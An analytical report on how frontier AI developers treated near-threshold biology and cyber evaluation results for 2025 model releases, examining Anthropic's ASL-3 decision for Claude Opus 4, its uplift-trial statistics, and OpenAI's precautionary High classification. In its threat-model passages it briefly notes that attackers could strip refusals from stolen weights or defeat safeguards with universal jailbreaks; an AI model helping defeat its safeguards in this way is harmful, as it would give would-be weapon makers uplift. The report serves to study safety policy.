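# Precautionary safeguards after early-warning results in the frontier AI releases of 2025

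## What is an early-warning result, and what is it supposed to trigger?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release. They worry most about abilities such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks. Many also have a written policy, called a frontier safety framework, that lists the abilities they consider too dangerous to release under ordinary protections and sets out what they will do when a model has them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. They describe the core of a good one as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards have to reach a matching level, and a company that can't meet that level should pause.

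An early-warning result is a test result that comes close to the danger threshold in a company's own policy, or no longer shows that the model is safely below it. Such a result is meant to trigger action before anyone has established that the model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released five models with results of this kind: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. No company had shown that its model had crossed the threshold, but each strengthened its safeguards in response to the results.

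### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

OpenAI's June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* gives the basic reason for testing. The skills that make a model useful for drug discovery or vaccine design could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The most important one for the 2025 releases concerns biology, and the three companies worded it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls this threshold CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a level called High capability, which in biology means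 meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The relevant one, CBRN Uplift Level 1, covers a model that can significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

All of these are statements about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's is those available in 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Since chatbots were already common in 2023, a model probably has to help a little more to provide uplift over Anthropic's baseline.

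Nobody can measure such a threshold directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and waiting to see whether they build a weapon. Developers instead use question sets on laboratory work, long planning tasks, questioning of the model by biosecurity experts (red-teaming), and trials in which volunteers draft a plan with or without the model's help. They run many of these tests on a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, because an attacker could strip out the refusals after stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or get around them with a jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards). In its policy, Anthropic told its testers to assume that both theft and jailbreaks could happen.

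### The novice threat model

A threat model describes who might do harm, how, and what stands in their way. The companies use much the same threat model for biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) draws on developers' frameworks to identify three requirements that they largely share: the users are non-experts, the model's help makes it possible to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the uplift from its expert-level instruction is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

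Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the fullest description. It concerns a person with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, and no specialist experience. The project takes weeks or months and involves many steps, some of which are likely to fail. A non-expert would need to return to the model with dozens of queries to complete it, so the model's help would be closer to long supervision than to a recipe.

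A novice who tricks a model into giving one answer is still stuck at the next step. The tests therefore tend to use long tasks, where one correct answer counts for little. For the same reason, Anthropic aims its safeguards chiefly at the universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.

The focus on novices reflects a worry, stated by Anthropic, that a model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage. Higher thresholds cover help for people who are already capable. Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerns state weapons programmes, and part of OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts developing a novel threat.

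Anthropic named some weaknesses in the threat model. Its main analysis provisionally left out the case where a novice gets a good plan from one short session and then carries it out alone. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters relative to book knowledge. Most experts it surveyed thought practical know-how was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If they are right, AI models become dangerous at a lower level of capability than the tests assume.

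### Why the warning comes before the line

An alert threshold is a test result set below a capability threshold to warn that a model may soon reach it. The warning margin is the distance between the capability threshold and the point that triggers a response, and it can be measured in test score or in time.

A margin is needed partly because test results are noisy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) cautions that its error bars mostly capture chance variation across repeated attempts at the same problems. They leave out much of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow on a small test. Web access also distorts scores, because a model that looks up an answer gets credit for reasoning it didn't do. Trials with people are also small, and Anthropic's had groups of eight to ten.

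Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps) may reveal more capability. Anthropic's policy included a safety margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after the test, though the company said such effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

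Early-warning thresholds also have to allow for progress between tests. Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Models can improve a lot in six months. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) records a fivefold improvement on one coding benchmark and a doubling on another within about a year. Google therefore sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays under one, models developed before the next regular test are unlikely to reach the CCL.

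Safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began work on its stronger protections while its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

Suppose a test of biological planning runs from 0 to 100, and experts judge that any model able to guide a novice would score at least 40. A score below 40 would show that a model is below the capability threshold, which makes this a rule-out test. A score of 55 wouldn't show that a model has reached the threshold, because the model may know the right facts and still be unable to turn them into a working plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) applies the same logic to multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

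Showing that a model has crossed the line requires a rule-in test, a harder test on which a high score is positive evidence of danger. If the rule-in mark is 75 on the same scale, a model that scores between 40 and 75 is in a middle zone, where it has failed the rule-out test but not met the rule-in mark. More work on the same test may not settle whether the model has crossed the line.

If repeat runs differ by 3 points, cleverer prompting usually adds 5, and scores climb by 7 between rounds of testing, the alert threshold goes 15 points below the rule-out mark, at 25. A model that scores 30 triggers the alert. Correcting for noise and prompting raises its score to 38, still just under the rule-out mark, but its successor may well cross it.

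In practice, a single test rarely has both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. Rule-in evidence usually comes from separate experiments with human participants, which are slow and complicated to run. Anthropic did set both thresholds for a set of long virology tasks, with rule-out below 50% and rule-in above 80%. Results in between called for additional evaluation.

### What the three policies required in mid-2025

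Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, according to the company's list of versions. It required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not shown that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. To show this, staff had to map the plausible threats, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required, try hard to draw those skills out, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough.

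If it wasn't, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". For CBRN-3, that meant applying AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, the set of deployment and security safeguards above the company's ASL-2 baseline. The deployment safeguards protect against persistent attempts at misuse, and the security safeguards protect against theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. The company also had to check that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. Precautionary activation means applying the safeguards a threshold requires before establishing that the model has crossed it, and the policy prescribed this. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk.

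Version 2.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 4 February 2025, and the company updated it that September, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Version 2.0 centred on "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that flagged when a model might reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next round of tests. The threshold was meant to leave a "safety buffer", and if progress made that buffer too small, Google could test more often or move the threshold.

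After an alert, Google had to assess how close the model was to the CCL, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan for an internal governance body to approve. The rules did not specify what the plan had to contain. It could pause deployment or further development, or just add more tests if the model was still far from the CCL. Stelling and colleagues find similarly discretionary wording across most of the industry's frameworks, and argue that it makes company decisions hard to predict. Google had a firmer requirement for models that had reached a misuse CCL. Before general release, a governance body had to approve a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. The misuse rules had no equivalent of Anthropic's "act as though" for a model that might or might not have reached a CCL.

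The same procedure applied to cyberattacks, though the attackers considered there are more skilled than novices. Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1 covers models that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, including for fairly well-resourced groups.

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 had no separate alert tier, only two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capability in biology, and it committed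 to halting development of any such model until it had. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels of its earlier framework, saying they had played no part in its operations.

Two provisions in OpenAI's framework served partly as alerts. First, its automated tests had "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. When a model passed one, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, could declare the capability threshold crossed or order a deeper investigation. Second, if a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, the company would start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI's June 2025 post was a warning of this second kind. It said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology and placed its existing model o3 below that threshold. That summer, OpenAI treated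 a model as High while the question was still open. The framework doesn't include this among the advisory group's possible decisions, though the list isn't presented as exhaustive.

### Near the line, or perhaps already over it

An alert, as with the model at 30 on the invented scale, means that a model is near the line but still below it. A failed rule-out, as with the model at 55, means that the evidence no longer shows that a model is below the line, so it may already be over.

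An alert and a failed rule-out call for different responses. After an alert, the company urgently needs to work out how soon the next model might cross the threshold and whether the safeguards will be ready. It can keep offering the current model under its existing protections while it tests more often and builds better ones. A failed rule-out concerns the model about to be released. More frequent testing won't protect anyone if that model is already dangerous, so the company has to hold it back or switch on the safeguards while harder tests continue. A company that treats a failed rule-out as an alert may release a dangerous model with nothing more than a plan, while one that treats an alert as a failed rule-out will burden biologists with blocked requests before there is any need.

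The companies' documents did not always distinguish an alert from a failure to rule out that a model had reached a CCL. Google's card for Deep Think is the clearest example. Google defines an alert as a warning that a model may reach a CCL before the next tests. The card's cyberattack result fits that definition, because the model met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. For CBRN, the card also places the model "at early alert threshold", but it calls for further study to determine whether the model has reached the CCL. Google therefore labeled a failure to rule out the CBRN CCL as an alert.

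It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT agent describes an early warning or a possible threshold crossing. The company wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Lacking definitive evidence means only that OpenAI had not established that the model crossed the threshold, which could be true whether the model was close to it or far below. "On the cusp" suggests an early warning. But OpenAI also argued that several small gains can add up to a threshold crossing, and its decision to apply the full safeguards makes most sense if it thought this might already have happened.

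Anthropic was the clearest of the three, but not entirely clear. Its system card for Opus 4 explicitly describes a failed rule-out. In announcing the safeguards, Anthropic likewise said it had not determined whether the model required them, but it also welcomed the chance to refine them "before we needed them", which assumes that the model was still below the threshold. It also described the step as something its policy "allows", although the policy required it once the rule-out had failed. Some of the confusion comes from the policy itself. A model known to be just under the threshold is hardly "sufficiently far below" it, yet a footnote treats that case separately and suggests only that further training might be limited until ASL-3 measures are in place.

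Some press coverage then dropped the distinction between an early warning and a confirmed capability. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant ChatGPT agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it had no definitive evidence of this. The Decoder wrote that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", although Google had reported only reaching alert thresholds.

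The table lists the five releases by what each company had established. It lists GPT-5 as gpt-5-thinking, the name of its reasoning version. OpenAI repeated its finding on ChatGPT agent almost word for word for that version.

| Date | Model | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 (preview) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber alert reached; CCL not reached | Mitigations; more frequent testing |
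| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 not ruled out | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High capability in biology | Treated as High; matching safeguards |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN alert reached, CCL undecided; cyber alert still met | Extra CBRN mitigations, backed by an internal safety case; cyber measures continued |
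| August 2025 | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | No definitive evidence of High capability in biology | Treated as High; matching safeguards |

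## Why did Anthropic release Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests no longer showed that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, so its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic had already decided, after launching its previous model, to apply those safeguards to its next top model whatever the tests showed. Alongside Opus 4, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. That decision depended much more on the test results and is harder to defend.

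### The warning from Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025, after judging it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold, according to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Normally, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests a model and writes a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises it. The early results for Sonnet 3.7 were complicated enough that the two teams went through several rounds of this before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

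Volunteers helped by Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.1 times as high as those of volunteers without it. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, between the rule-out threshold of 50% and the rule-in threshold of 80%, and beat the human baseline on a set of virology questions. But no volunteer, with or without the model, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, and biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that the model still made errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic concluded that the model's help was limited, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

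Anthropic had kept an earlier model under ASL-2, based on other evidence, after one test failed to rule out the need for ASL-3.

After the launch, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 safeguards in place for its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet established that they were needed. It said it wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them, and expected to need practice running and refining them.

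Taken literally, this means that no test result could have led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. Bad enough results could still have delayed the release, because the company's policy required a check that the model didn't need ASL-4, and Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic said Opus 4 was still far from that level. The model did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the automated tests for ASL-4, and an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity who questioned it over two days thought it unlikely to give other experts a worrying amount of help with novel weapons.

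### The planning trial

Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition uplift trial, in which people tried to plan how to acquire a weapon with or without Claude, was the test closest to the company's threat model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one such trial, Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two outside firms, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with extended thinking and research tools but without safeguards, and they received no hints on how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

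The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for people with Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant had critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic's follow-up post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

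Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less in the trial would keep risk at an acceptable level, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3."

This decision was more cautious than it may seem, because Anthropic considered the limit conservative. The limits came from an analysis of what uplift would mean in a real-world trial, where people need materials, hands-on skill and persistence as well as a plan. A written exercise leaves out most of that, so the same uplift is weaker evidence of danger in a written exercise than in a real-world trial. Anthropic still applied similar limits to the written exercise, and declined to clear a model that scored below the lower limit.

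The upper limit makes less sense. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic didn't state the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, perfect plans from every participant would have produced an uplift of only 4, and the trial could never have shown significant additional risk by this measure. A fivefold limit is easier to understand for real attempts, where unaided novices would presumably succeed so rarely that their success rate could easily rise fivefold.

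The company also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8 but did not define the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it might mean the gain divided by the assisted score. On that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold ratio, and Opus 4's raw uplift is 0.6. If the term instead means the difference between the scores, Opus 4's raw uplift is 0.38, and no model could have reached 0.8 because that would require an assisted score of 105%.

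Anthropic had used more workable cutoffs for Sonnet 3.7. Before that trial, it registered an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and took scores below 50% to suggest that several key steps were wrong. By those cutoffs, the Opus 4 group, at 63%, would have been in the middle and the Sonnet 4 group, at 42%, below the lower one. That fits Anthropic's eventual decisions better than the multiples do. However, the Opus 4 card doesn't mention these cutoffs, and Deloitte had updated its rubric in the meantime, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The cutoffs also fit awkwardly with Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, since the two groups using that model had averaged 50% and 57%, neither of them below the lower cutoff.

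### How much a trial of this size can settle

Taken at face value, the error bars range from 12% to 38% for the control group and from 50% to 76% for the Opus 4 group. The ratio of the Opus 4 group's result to the control group's could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 (50/38) to about 6.3 (76/12). That range includes both of Anthropic's limits, so on this reading the trial is compatible with either acceptable risk or significant additional risk.

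This is probably too pessimistic, since it takes the top of one group's range and the bottom of the other's. How much too pessimistic depends on what the ± means, which Anthropic didn't say. It might be a standard deviation (how much individual participants differed), a standard error (how far a group's average could be off by chance), or a 95% confidence interval for the average.

The 13 points are very unlikely to be a standard error. In a group of eight, that would mean a standard deviation of about 37 points. If scores run from 0 to 100, a group averaging 25 can only be that spread out if most people score close to zero and a couple score close to 100. That would be a strange result for a control group using the same internet.

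If the ± is a standard deviation and each group had eight people, each average has a standard error of 13/√8, or about 4.6 points. That is 18% of the control score and 7% of the Opus 4 score, which combine to an error of about 20% in the ratio. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.5 gives a rough 95% interval of 1.7 to 3.7. The table gives this calculation for both models, along with a version that treats the ± as a 95% interval.

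| Meaning of the ± | Uplift with Opus 4 | Uplift with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremes of the error bars | 1.3 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| Standard deviation, eight per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for each average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

On either of the more plausible readings, the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 but stays below 5. The trial does show that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, because a gap of 38 points is far too large to be due to chance, even in groups this small. In a related trial with 24 novices in three groups of eight, Anthropic also found that people using a model without safeguards did significantly better than people with only internet search.

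Determining whether the uplift was really below 2.8 takes much more precision. If the true figure was 2.53 and individual scores varied by 13 points, Anthropic would have needed more than a hundred people in each group to show that it was below 2.8. If the control group's average had been only slightly lower, at 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 scores would have given an uplift of almost 2.9. Grading matters even more. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was about 2.1 in its own system card but 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric, a change much larger than the gap between 2.53 and 2.8.

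So Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. But it gave neither a figure for how close to the limit is too close nor a confidence interval for the ratio, so outsiders couldn't check its judgement that the result was "sufficiently close".

### The other biology tests

Opus 4 was harder to clear on the two long-form virology tasks, which the model carries out by itself with software tools. It scored 0.83 on one and 0.72 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, which put it in the middle zone on both.

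Opus 4's score of 0.83 was above the 80% rule-in threshold, so by Anthropic's own definitions it was positive evidence that the model had the capability in question. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its "level of concern". There is a decent reason not to make more of them. The company labelled the two scores "max of 5" and "pass@5", which normally means a model is scored on its best result in five attempts. A novice with five answers might not know which to follow. Anthropic made this argument about a different test, on creative biology, where it preferred the average score because an attacker couldn't verify which answers were correct. It didn't apply the argument to the virology tasks, where doing so would presumably have lowered both models' scores.

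By contrast, Opus 4 scored well below the threshold on the bioweapons knowledge questions. Deloitte staff wrote the 33 questions, and the threshold was to match or beat experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17. Anthropic puts little trust in this test because people grade the answers by hand and the results vary. Sonnet 3.7's score is 17 in its own system card and 18 in the later one.

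Deloitte staff also spent three days questioning versions of the models with and without refusals. The test had no numerical mark, and the staff had to report whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, and some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

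The table sets out the published results for the ASL-3 question.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
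| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Multimodal virology questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close on three, reached none |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Complete the whole task for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

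### Which evidence carried the decision

Differences in the planning trial, the virology tasks and the red-teaming explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. The other results in the table don't explain it, since the models had the same score on the knowledge questions, both scored above the expert average on the multimodal questions, and neither completed the screening task. In its summary of reasons, Anthropic put most weight on the virology results, "more concerning behavior" in the red-teaming sessions, and Opus 4's better use of tools in long tasks. It added that several outside red-teaming partners thought the model "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested."

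Of these, the virology result is the strongest quantitative evidence, since it's the only one above a rule-in threshold. The planning trial is closer to the actual threat but too imprecise to show whether the model was above or below 2.8. The red-teamers' impression may have mattered as much as either. Experts who talk to a model for days can notice that it recovers from mistakes or keeps a long project on track, which a score on separate questions would miss. But such impressions are hard to compare across models, and Anthropic published only a few sentences of what the experts reported.

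The critical failures are the best evidence against needing ASL-3, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. If nobody with Opus 4 could write a plan without a mistake that would ruin it, perhaps the model could not yet guide a novice through the whole process. That reasoning had helped keep Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 three months earlier. But the participants had two days, while the attackers in Anthropic's threat model have weeks or months to find and fix their mistakes, and the company reported that failures were becoming less common.

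Anthropic's policy required safety to be shown, and the mixed results made that hard to do for Opus 4. Ho and Berg, who are outside Anthropic, don't think that existing tests give strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to build bioweapons. But they think the tests make it plausible, so they consider Anthropic's precaution "largely justified". They also say that one could call the exact decision process "rather opaque".

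The public evidence may leave out information that mattered to the decision. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. British and American government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, but the system card doesn't report what they found. The decision-makers also received the best scores from every version of the models that Anthropic tested during training, while the card mostly gives results for the final versions.

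Anthropic had also promised earlier to use ASL-3 whatever the tests showed, so the results may have changed very little about how it released Opus 4 and mainly changed what it could say about the release. If the model had tested clearly below the threshold, Anthropic could have described ASL-3 as a rehearsal. But it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so ASL-3 was required.

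### Would a fixed rule have given the same result?

Anthropic published marks for individual tests but no rule for combining them. Several simple rules are possible, and they give different answers.

Both models would have been released under ASL-2 if Anthropic had relied only on the planning trial, with 2.8 as the limit. If one failed rule-out on a virology task had been enough to require ASL-3, both would have needed it, and so would Sonnet 3.7. The multimodal virology questions would also have put all three models under ASL-3, because each beat the expert average. Anthropic dismissed that test as saturated, meaning that models now score too high on it for the results to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was about 44%. Either way, Anthropic's own threshold for the test was beating the expert average.

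If Anthropic had required ASL-3 for any model that passed a rule-in mark on the virology tasks, the outcome would have been the same, because Opus 4 passed one and Sonnet 4 passed none. But the company would then have had to announce that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, when its position was that it couldn't tell whether the model had.

The rule closest to the spirit of the policy would require the whole plausible range of uplift to be below 2.8. Whether Sonnet 4 passes depends on the meaning of the ± in the planning trial, which Anthropic didn't define. If it is a standard deviation, the range extends to 3.7 for Opus 4 and 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4 fails, so this rule also matches the actual outcome. If it is a 95% confidence interval, Sonnet 4's range extends to 3.0 and it fails too.

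Nobody could have predicted the decision from the published results. For Opus 4, Anthropic's judgement led to more caution. But a less careful company could have used the same results to argue that ASL-2 was good enough, because 2.53 is below 2.8, 17 is far below 27, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had accepted much the same argument for Sonnet 3.7.

### Did Anthropic hold both models to the same standard?

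Anthropic justified keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 mostly by comparing it with other models. People using it in the planning trial gained much less than people using Opus 4. Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. It had improved on some of the long virology tasks, but to a much smaller degree. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to require ASL-3.

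These findings agree across different kinds of test, so there is little doubt that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 in biology. But the policy's criterion was whether Sonnet 4 was sufficiently far below CBRN-3, and the evidence on that is thinner.

The virology tasks are the clearest problem. Only a score below the rule-out threshold could have cleared Sonnet 4, and it scored above that threshold on both tasks. Anthropic wrote, correctly, that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". In its separate report on activating ASL-3, the company went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern." That is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5% on a test where only a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out.

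The planning trial is better evidence for Sonnet 4, but its participants used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned more testing and didn't expect it to change the decision. It may well have been right, since 1.70 is far below 2.8. But the true figure for the released model was probably somewhat higher, and the margin of error was already wide.

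Sonnet 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7 is reassuring only if Sonnet 3.7 was clearly safe, and Sonnet 3.7 had itself scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. In the same system card, Anthropic declined to treat a score close to Sonnet 3.7's on its creative biology test as a strong rule-out for ASL-4, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. The same caution applies when Sonnet 4 is compared with Sonnet 3.7 to rule out ASL-3.

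Anthropic could answer that its rules for the middle zone called for additional evaluation, and that the planning trial and the red-teaming provided it. This defence is fair and consistent with how the company had treated Sonnet 3.7, but it means that the two Claude 4 models faced different standards of proof. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though its planning result was on the safe side of the limit, but not to Sonnet 4, whose virology results were on the wrong side of theirs. Anthropic seems to have formed an overall view of each model and then read the individual tests in light of it. That was cautious for Opus 4. Applying ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 as well would have been more cautious, but it would have required extra computing and wrongly blocked some questions on a second model.

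In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and called it the most capable model in that group. The report's summary of the tests gives an "ASL-3 threshold" of 2.8 times for the planning trial and 0.8 for the virology tasks, but does not mention the 50% rule-out mark. By then Claude Haiku 4.5, another model under ASL-2, had scored 0.76 on the first virology task.

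## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability in biology?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in July 2025 because it thought a series of small improvements might have carried its models over the threshold, even though no test had shown this. Three weeks later it treated GPT-5 the same way, but mainly to prepare for stronger versions of the model. Between the two releases, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after concluding that the model was below High. Yet on external biology tests, GPT-5 and a deliberately strengthened gpt-oss-120b both performed about as well as o3, an older model that OpenAI had also placed below High.

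### "On the cusp" since February

The warnings began in February 2025 with the system card for OpenAI's *deep research*, a tool that browses the web over many steps and writes a report. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. It expected models to gain this ability soon.

In April the company released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* repeats the February warning almost word for word, but the Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in every area it tracks. The company therefore didn't have to write a Safeguards Report, which describes its protections and the remaining risk, but it added some protections anyway.

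In June, OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach High but gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones. In its post, OpenAI admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but it refused to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

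On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first release it treated as High capability in biology. The model belongs to the same family as o3. It combines deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that controls a web browser, and can run code.

### The cumulative-gains argument

In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave an argument with five premises:

1. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of High.
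2. ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them.
3. Each recent improvement may look minor by itself.
4. Several such improvements together can move a model over the threshold.
5. There was no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI concluded that it should apply the safeguards for High capability as a precaution.

The premises show at most that the model might have reached the High capability threshold. To reach its conclusion, OpenAI also has to assume that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is much worse than putting them on a harmless one. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, came close to saying so in a post quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). Barak couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice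 to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the burden of the safeguards, including the legitimate questions they block. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever p × L exceeds C. If L is a thousand times C, any probability above one in a thousand is enough, so OpenAI doesn't need anything like definitive evidence.

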